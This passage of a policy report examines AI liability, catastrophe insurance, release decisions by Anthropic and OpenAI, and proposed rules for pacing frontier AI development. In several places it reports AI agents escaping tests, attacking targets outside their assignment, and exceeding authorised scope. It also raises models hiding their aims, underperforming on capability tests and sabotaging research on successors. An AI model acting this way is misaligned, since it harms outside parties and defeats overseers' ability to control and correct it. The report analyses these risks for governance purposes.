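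### Could a court find the numbers?

The $18 billion award depends on estimates of how likely the catastrophe is, how much harm it would do, and how often smaller cases occur. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the right award falls to $1.8 billion, while at 1 per cent it rises to $180 billion, which would bankrupt the company.

Experts cannot narrow the range much. Those surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, but the researchers say such figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The question also covered the whole world, while a jury would need the probability for one system on the day its developer decided to use it.

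Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because the system has already failed in an informative way. The point about juries is good, although jurors who have just heard about a frightening failure may overestimate how likely a worse one was. The claim that every policy relies on an estimate is less convincing, because a regulator can order a developer to disconnect its test machines without deciding whether the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent.

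A rough estimate of the unrealised danger might still be better than the present rule, which counts it as zero. But the threat of damages influences developers only if they can predict the award. A legislature could make awards more predictable by fixing sums for particular failures, such as an agent escaping a closed test, though fixed sums would fit individual cases less well.

Financial markets might also help. Investors in a *catastrophe bond* earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest rate gives some idea of how likely they think the disaster is. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) doubt that this would work well for frontier AI, because developers know much more about the danger than investors do.

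### Would smaller cases come first?

The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 were close to the cases Weil has in mind. Both affected outsiders, and more capable agents might have done much more damage.

A court can award damages for a near miss only if somebody sues. When an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access in September, there was no obvious victim to bring a case. A company that did suffer harm might prefer to settle quietly with a developer whose technology it uses.

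Some disasters might also come without a smaller one first as a warning. A terrorist who used a model to make a biological weapon might succeed the first time. A model that hid its aims until it could carry them out would behave well before that. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect few such warnings.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to awards without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore base the award on how far the cheapest precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. This condition is sensible, but it requires the court to estimate a fourth number.

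### Making developers buy insurance

Insurance can put a price on risk before any harm occurs. Weil suggests that legislators require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that increase with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy could not train or release the model. The insurer would have its own money at stake and less reason than the developer to be optimistic.

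Today's insurance policies would not do this job. Trout reports that they almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and cap the payment for each claim. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects that a few would offer perhaps several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payment. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million, which is 0.05 per cent of the harm in the trillion-dollar illustration.

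Trout recommends requiring the few developers at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. They could not meet this requirement with a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because the parent would still be judging its own risk. He expects a broader requirement of about $100 million per company to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it and the largest companies would use their captives.

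Ordinary insurers may not want to sell the larger policy. Trout would encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, and would have the government threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers did not form one. American nuclear operators own such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to demand that the others take care.

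An AI mutual would face problems that the nuclear one does not. It might have only half a dozen members, too few to spread a very large loss. Its inspectors would see the secrets of rival companies, and any common safety conditions would have to comply with competition law. One disaster could also reduce the value of every member just when the mutual needed their money.

Insurers would also struggle to price the risk. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied insurers that cover hacking, doubt that AI insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones. Trout concedes much of this criticism but answers that insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack particular safeguards, and can charge companies more as their operations grow. A premium based on size would make rapid expansion more expensive even if the insurer knew little about the company's safety work.

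Insurance can make companies more careless because somebody else pays for their accidents. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that insurance settles who pays, that the law still has to decide who is responsible, and that checks on how an AI system operates need to connect the two. The insurers with the best record do their own checks. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on the findings.

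### The nuclear scheme

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made it possible to insure American nuclear power. It limits what the industry must pay after an accident and divides the cost into layers. The table uses rounded figures from Trout and colleagues.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurers, from premiums paid by the plant's operator | $500 million |
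| Second layer | All reactor operators together, charged after the accident | $13 billion |
| Remainder | Taxpayers, if Congress votes the money; otherwise the victims | No fixed sum |

Trout and colleagues assign the remainder to the government. The original Act included a federal guarantee, which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes as the last resort above private insurance. Congress later replaced that guarantee with the operators' shared layer. The current law only commits Congress to reviewing a larger disaster and deciding what to do.

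No accident has tested the scheme very hard. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million, and the operators have never had to use the second layer.

The shared layer is the most useful part for AI, because it gives every company a financial reason to worry about its most careless rival. But it would not cover a trillion-dollar disaster. The two nuclear layers together would pay for 1.35 per cent of one, and Weil estimates that sharing liability among several parties would increase the largest loss they could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

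Weil opposes the nuclear model for AI mainly because it limits liability. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so the law can concentrate on compensating victims. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes and therefore look for ways to prevent them. Trout replies that a high limit would do little harm, because the prospect of losses above a certain size would not make companies much more careful.

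The effect of a legal limit on liability depends on its level. The company in the illustration can pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, so a limit above that would change nothing. A limit of $13 billion would cut its expected yearly loss from $100 million to $13 million, and lawmakers would have to make up the difference with safety regulation. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, does not claim that insurance can fully replace such regulation.

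### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without victims having to prove carelessness. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files.

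The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for business. It will therefore help the patient who received an overdose more than the hospital whose computers went down, and Hugging Face could not use it against OpenAI. Manufacturers can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state removes that defence. The defence matters for frontier models because they are especially likely to fail in ways nobody could have discovered.

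A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of these cases. For claims based on fault, it would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by an AI system must therefore still rely mainly on national laws, which vary by country.

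### American law

Liability in the United States comes mostly from state law, and courts have only begun to apply it to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and also allowed claims against Google, which had links to the company. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle, so the case will not produce a final ruling on whether the design was defective.

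In the same month as the Florida decision, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzling money. The court found, among other things, that the host had not shown that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The two decisions suggest that product liability may be the easier route for people who suffer physical harm from a chatbot. They offer little guidance on a research agent that escapes before the developer has sold anything, because there may be no product.

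Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. A 2025 Rhode Island bill went further and proposed strict liability for some harms to people who were not using the system.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Senate negotiators were also considering a *duty of care* that would require frontier developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This duty would help victims only if the final law let them rely on it in court. Lau and colleagues reported that the business group Leadership Now Project included AI liability rules in a plan it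 published after the November elections.

A federal law that preempted state AI rules could remove legal claims that people can bring today, unless Congress expressly preserved them or created new ones.

### Does liability remove the reward for being first?

Liability can make developers pay for harm to others, but it doesn't remove the incentive to beat a rival. Suppose two developers are competing for a market worth $200 billion. If one waits six months to release its model, the expected harm falls by $2 billion, but its chance of winning the market falls by five percentage points, an expected loss of $10 billion. Even if that developer had to pay for all the harm, it would still choose not to wait.

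If both waited, neither would lose ground to the other and each would reduce the expected harm by $2 billion. Full liability would not make them wait, because each is still better off moving first. Similarly, in Gan's model, developers who counted all the danger they added still went much faster than under a common rule. Damages could in theory be high enough to offset the prize, but in this example they would have to be five times the harm. Courts base damages on what victims lost, and even Weil's larger awards are meant only to match the expected harm.

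Trout reaches a similar view from the companies' behaviour, though he relies on intuition rather than measurement. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and he considers the race for market share at least as important as the inability to pay.

Liability law also does not cover some of the harm that racing causes. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. A court might hold OpenAI liable for the damage, but it would not hold Meta liable for speeding up the race.

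Liability would still reduce recklessness in the race by making carelessness more expensive for every developer the courts can reach, so a careful company would be at less of a disadvantage. In the example, waiting would break even if it reduced the chance of winning by one percentage point, and would be worthwhile if it reduced it by less. Liability is therefore most useful against shortcuts that bring a small lead. Weil accepts that race dynamics may need international coordination and exemptions from competition law.

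### Should careful companies get a safe harbour?

Supporters of a safe harbour, or conditional protection from claims, argue that companies cannot plan for lawsuits with unpredictable outcomes, and that small developers are the least able to bear the uncertainty. Protection could also reward a company for adopting a good standard before the law requires it. Ohio has used this approach for cybersecurity since 2018, giving businesses that follow a recognised security programme a defence against some claims over stolen data.

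Fear of lawsuits can make safety worse. Trout and colleagues describe how companies and insurers suppress the findings of investigations because victims could use them as evidence. If the law kept some accident reports out of court, developers might investigate more honestly and warn one another sooner. Victims would still need access to the underlying facts, or the protection would hide the developer's fault.

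Broader protection is harder to defend. Trout and colleagues warn against blanket immunity in exchange for certification, which they consider a cruder substitute for liability insurance. A certified developer would have little financial reason to fix a danger that the standard had missed. Standards for frontier AI are likely to miss some dangers, and a developer that can choose its own evaluator may find a lenient one. If an accident followed, the victims would bear the cost.

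Several proposals would have protected developers from liability in return for fairly modest effort. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from many claims over mistakes made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, mainly in return for publishing technical information. An early version of California's SB 813 offered certified developers a defence in injury cases. An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

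American law on medical devices ties the protection more closely to the quality of the review. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design of a device that passed the federal government's most demanding safety review. In 1996 it had refused the same protection to the maker of a device that passed a much lighter review. AI has no comparable review yet, so a similar rule would give developers little protection today.

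A narrower safe harbour could protect a developer only from punitive damages, and only while its safeguards met a current standard. Victims would still receive compensation. But Weil would use punitive damages to make developers take the risk of a catastrophe into account. Lawmakers who wanted both that incentive and the safe harbour would have to make the standard demanding enough to take the place of punitive damages.

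## Who should decide when a model is released, and to whom?

American developers mostly decide when to release a model and who may use it. In June 2026 the US government overruled one of them, but it had to use a power meant for controlling exports. Politicians and companies have proposed several permanent procedures, but none had become law by early December. Most of the proposals focus on release, although a model can do harm while only its developer is using it.

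### What a developer can take back

A developer can widen access to a model step by step. The table starts with the form that is easiest to reverse.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and their agents | Almost everything: it can retrain the model, switch it off or never release it |
| Selected partners | Named organisations under contract | It can end access, and ask each partner what went wrong |
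| Staged release | Vetted users first, wider groups later | It can stop before the next stage or remove a function |
| Public access through an interface | Anyone with an account | It can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | It can publish a warning or a better version, but cannot change or recall existing copies |

When people use a model through an interface, each request goes to the developer's computers, where the developer can record or refuse it. An open-weight model runs on the user's machine, where the user can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

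Withdrawing a model does not undo the harm it has already caused or erase a hacking tool it has already written. Internal deployment is the easiest kind of deployment to end, but it can still be very dangerous because a new model may have few safeguards and wide access to the company's systems. If someone steals the trained parameters, the developer has no more control over the copies than if it had published them.

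OpenAI used staged release as early as 2019, when it published GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps over nine months, starting with a small version and ending with the full one. It reported no strong evidence of misuse during that time. Some researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger, a complaint that returned in 2026.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI decided in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses it to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Anthropic described the model as far more capable than any publicly available system. Early access gives defenders a chance to repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool for finding them.

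Anthropic made this judgement itself, and the members of its consortium gained a tool that their competitors could not buy. A hospital software company outside the consortium may have had as good a reason to check its products. AI Central cites an April analysis on the website ProMarket that argued the arrangement could violate American competition law and that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access.

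The restriction was short. In June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for public use. OpenAI took a similar approach with its strongest model three months later.

OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra under its frontier safety framework, which has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach that level. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities.

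OpenAI therefore restricted a function and let most customers have the rest of the model. This loses less revenue than holding the whole model back, but it works only if the safeguards do. A test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, shows how much a limited release can depend on them. The institute tried an early version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity, switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that they relied on, although nobody had asked it to. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests were simulated, so these figures do not show how often the public version would misbehave.

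Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It shelved the model because internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Selecting customers carefully helps against criminals who would ask for an attack, but much less against a model that exceeds its instructions. A bank could ask an agent in good faith to test one server and find that the agent has broken into another company's.

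OpenAI again set the test and judged the result. Google announced Argon two days after the Reuters report, and Anthropic released two more models in November, so neither company stopped releasing models in response. Because OpenAI still had Astra to sell, the decision cost it less than it would cost a company whose next model was its only competitive one.

These decisions are evidence that developers sometimes hold back a valuable product. But each company chose its own criterion, and no outside body had a dedicated procedure for ordering a different result.

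### When Washington decided

On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict who could use them. It cited concerns about *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found one for Fable. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied by cutting off all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Both models went offline worldwide.

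Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future model releases and report malicious activity (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Neither side explained what technical changes had made the models safe enough.

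At the government's request, OpenAI limited that month's launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The June order shows that a government can stop a released model quickly. It is much weaker evidence that the government can make such decisions well, because nobody published the test results or the reason for the reversal. Export controls are also poorly suited to the problem. They are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but an American criminal could exploit the same jailbreak, and a model that escapes its developer's control could do harm without a foreign user.

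### Testing without a veto

On 2 June, before the export order, OpenAI had proposed a permanent procedure in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests models by agreement, would have to test the most capable models before their public release. It would examine each model and its safeguards and could recommend changes, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

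The law would also give CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

A test can still be useful if the tester has no power to block a release. A company that ignored a published warning would struggle to claim later that the danger was unforeseeable, and it might lose customers. But in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. She grants that OpenAI's design avoids making one official the censor of every model, which is an advantage.

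The deadline also allows untested models to be released when several arrive at once. Suppose the law gives CAISI 30 days, a full test takes 20 days and only one team can do it. If three developers submit models on the same day, the team will have tested the first model and half-tested the second by the deadline, without starting the third. All three developers are then free to release. Competition makes this situation likely, because companies try to answer one another's launches quickly.

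Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. More money would also help, although she expects the shortage of experts to matter more than the cost of computing. Because there are only about five frontier developers, she thinks the government might test the models faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors would. CAISI has already completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many of them before release, according to AI Central.

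### Proposals that would let the government stop a model

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill with federal safety standards, would give the Secretary of Commerce the stronger power to issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring quote the bill. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release.

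Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a separate bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reported that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get and disagreed about who should run the tests. They also discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would put the burden of proof partly on the company, which knows most about its own model.

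Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill of its own. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. Outside evaluators who found such a danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The bill would expressly bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

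| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Timing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | CAISI's tests, which the developer must publish | Release may go ahead if CAISI misses a legal deadline | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays in use until the Secretary acts | House bill under revision |
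| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | Possibly the developer's proof of reasonable precautions | Not settled | Talks stalled in September, before any text was public |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold | Evaluators report within 72 hours; the model stays in use until the judge acts | Private draft sent to lawmakers |

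Anthropic has practical reasons to want a judge involved. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* recounts that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to withdraw its best models in June. A judge would make officials present evidence and let the company answer it, which would make the power harder to use against a political opponent. Federal judges can also issue emergency orders within a day if the evidence is ready.

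The government may well not have the evidence ready. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government would therefore have to persuade the judge with a forecast. Suppose tests suggest a 2 per cent chance that a model will help somebody kill a million people within months, an expected loss of 20,000 lives. A model almost certain to kill 51 people has a far lower expected death toll, but it meets the threshold more clearly. Unless the law set a minimum probability, the judge would have to decide whether 2 per cent was enough.

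Anthropic's bill is also milder than the company's earlier comparison with aviation might suggest. Khan describes its June framework as similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing regime, with the government able to block or reverse deployments that fail. An airliner's manufacturer must satisfy the regulator before the aircraft carries passengers, whereas under the October draft the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous to stop its release. Anthropic says the bill represents its framework, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes a spokesperson calling the policies "sensible". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP.

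American merger law suggests a compromise. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the wait continues until about 30 days after the companies supply it. Officials who still want to stop the merger must then go to court. A similar rule for AI would give testers time to finish without letting them delay a release forever. It would need a faster procedure for models already in use, since a jailbreak may appear after testing ends.

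None of this is close to becoming law. Cruz said in late September that the senators had no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By November he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). He will no longer lead the committee in that Congress. CityNews reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on the core ideas a final law might contain.

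### Models that are dangerous before release

A compulsory test before public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

A bill inspired by that attack has the same gap. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack met neither condition.

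The bill's revenue test could leave another gap. It requires an operator to have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which on its face would exclude a new model in its first months.

OpenAI proposed periodic outside assessments of "highly capable internal deployments", but would require incident reports only for deployed models. The FRONTIER Act goes further because an emergency order could stop a company from using a model internally. Anthropic's draft seems to let the Commerce Department seek a similar restriction through the courts.

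Strict release rules could make the gap worse. If releasing a model brings tests, publicity and possible orders from regulators, a developer has more reason to keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. The company would lose some sales, but the model's help with research may be worth more in a race.

A rule could apply when a model gains a new kind of access. For example, a developer might need an outside check before it first lets the model's agents use the internet or work unsupervised on training a successor. Officials could not sensibly require a licence for every internal run, because researchers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Small experiments in a closed environment could continue without permission, though somebody would have to check that the environment was really closed.

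### How far the EU Act reaches

The EU's AI Act mostly applies to models that a developer has placed on the European market. It generally doesn't cover internal research models or tests before marketing, so Huijts warns that it may not apply to accidents in controlled tests. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to reduce certain risks, but he finds that it also does little about models that aren't part of a platform's service.

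The AI Act may still cover some internal models. Under its introductory text, a model used inside the company can count as being on the market if it is essential to a product or service for other people. An unreleased model that runs part of a commercial chatbot might therefore qualify, but one that a developer uses only for research and prototypes probably would not.

The Act also affects development indirectly. A developer that intends to sell a model in Europe must be able to show that it has assessed the risks, and under the code of practice, that work should begin well before release. This gives the company a reason to be careful when training future products. But the Act gives the European Commission little power over a model that the company never plans to sell.

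### The case for open weights, and against them

Open weights let researchers study a model's internals, alter it and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. A company that offers only an interface can change the model overnight or refuse access to a critic. Open models also put downward pressure on prices, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere.

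Open-weight models also protect users from decisions made elsewhere. In June, customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 because of a dispute between one company and one government. If they had downloaded an open-weight model, nobody could have switched it off.

That same feature makes a mistake permanent. If an open model turns out to help people make biological weapons, its developer may not learn of the misuse, let alone be able to stop it. Khan points out that incident reporting rules rely on the developer being able to monitor its model in use, so they do not fit open weights.

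The danger an open release adds depends on what people can already do without it. A model that writes phishing emails slightly better than existing open models adds little danger. The first open model that can break into well-defended networks by itself could add a great deal, even if customers of a closed developer had used the same ability safely for months. A rule based on dangerous abilities would therefore leave most open models unrestricted, whereas a general ban would sacrifice their benefits for little extra safety.

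Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier vary. Epoch AI, a research group, put the lag at about a year in late 2024 and, using a different measure that combines many tests, at an average of about three months in October 2025. Scores from September 2026 suggest that a gap remained. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its general index. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 on the same index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Index points do not convert directly into months, and a model can be close to the frontier in mathematics but far behind in hacking.

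The lag between closed and open models also matters for restricted release. If a closed model can find serious flaws in hospital software in April and an open one can do the same in July, defenders have three months to make repairs, and many hospitals would need longer. With a lag of a year, a programme such as Project Glasswing could achieve much more before everyone had the same ability.

A developer could also treat open weights as the last stage of release. It might offer the model through an interface for several months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. Researchers and small businesses would have to wait for the weights, and a small developer might struggle to pay for the computers needed to run the model in the meantime. Monitoring use through the interface would also not reveal dangers that appear only after users remove the safeguards,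 so testers would need to try removing them before the weights are published.

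## Could a government limit how fast its companies advance?

The US government could slow its frontier developers by limiting how much computing power they use and for what, which models they use in their research, or how much danger they create. Limits on computing power would be the easiest to check. A limit on danger would address the risk most directly, but it would depend on risk estimates that experts dispute. None of these limits is US law, and a president might not be able to impose one without Congress.

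A developer that has taken the precautions required by a safety standard can still put all its remaining chips into getting ahead of its rivals. A limit on pace reduces what it can gain by doing so. Suppose the law lets every developer use at most 5 per cent of its computing power for capability research. No developer can then gain a lead by using 50 per cent, and none has to worry that a rival will. They can still compete by using their 5 per cent more cleverly. In Gan's racing model, an even stricter common rule lengthened the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months.

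In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, proposed four possible limits in *How to pace the US frontier*: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a ban on using the newest models for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The group calls its proposals tentative and wrote them in about a week. It would start with the simplest limit and move towards the most demanding, but would not combine the minimum shares with the ban on new models.

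### A temporary pause

During a pause, developers would not be allowed to improve their most capable models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce this by requiring them to use all their computing power to run existing models (*inference*) for outside customers. Inspectors would check that no chips were training a model, and any chip that customers did not need would stand idle.

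A company that expected a pause could produce training data in advance and use it afterwards. Its engineers could also keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The AI Futures Project therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

A pause can change the risk of catastrophe even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a single regulated developer whose full-speed takeoff carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer's computing power keeps growing during the pause and it later spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance, because the developer spends the year running a model that is already dangerous.

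Safety research makes a pause much more valuable. If the developer moves the computers it uses for capability research to safety research for a year, starting six weeks into the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 20 per cent. The AI Futures Project would like to include such research in a pause but warns that inspectors would struggle to tell it from capability research.

### Minimum shares of computing power

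The second proposal would let training continue on a small scale. Developers would have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for capability research.

Requiring a company to devote 70 per cent of its computing power to paying customers could be a big change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If its computing power is split in the same proportions as its spending, that company would have to raise its customers' share from at most 27 per cent to 70 per cent.

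A developer could sell computing power to a friendly firm that used it to produce training data and sent the data back. To prevent this, auditors working inside the company would check that its customers were genuine, and developers would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers do.

The safety share is harder to check, because many experiments make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would make developers publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A developer that used this share for capability research would then do all the work, and its competitors would benefit too. But a developer that has to publish its code may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would start with a share of 5 per cent, small enough to tolerate even if companies used all of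 it for capability research, and raise it once the publication rules worked.

The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing power, so developers with a 5 per cent research share would progress as if they had 10 per cent. In Gan's equations, a 10 per cent share lengthens an 18-month takeoff period to about 28 months, compared with 33 months for a 5 per cent share without that boost.

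The government would test how capable new models were and adjust the shares accordingly. A developer might train its models to do badly on those tests, so testers would need to train the models further on research tasks to see whether hidden abilities appeared.

### Only older models for research

Under the third proposal, developers could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a much milder version. The public would usually get a new model before it helped to build its successor, which would give people time to find its faults. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research, for example by training its successor to share its aims.

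Auditors would check records of the newest models' activity to decide whether it counted as AI research. The likely loophole is that a developer could declare a model finished, then keep updating it during the nine-month wait. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's website doubted that officials could define the end of training, and worried that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence about how the new models behaved.

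Compared with minimum shares, the nine-month rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later, because a nine-month-old model is a bigger handicap when models are improving quickly. Nine months might still be too short. In Gan's analysis, a lag of 21 months is needed to delay any level of capability by a year.

### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would directly limit the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a developer's work over a coming period leads to one. The weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a ceiling, such as 1 per cent per company per month.

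Assessors would look at the next training run, how the company monitors the agents working inside it, and whether a named person could switch off a model that misbehaved. A developer could stay under the ceiling without slowing down by choosing a less efficient but safer design or paying for better monitoring. If it caught a model trying to influence its successor, it would have a strong reason to withdraw that model.

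Companies would try to persuade the assessors that their models were safe, and the AI Futures Project admits that it is hard to build an institution that can resist such pressure. A monthly ceiling also gives developers little reason to do safety research that might take years to produce results. The group thinks a good version could reduce the chance of takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent.

Gan compares these rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule's settings to suit each assumption. The pause in the table is the version that gives the freed computing power to safety research.

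| Rule | Main setting | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
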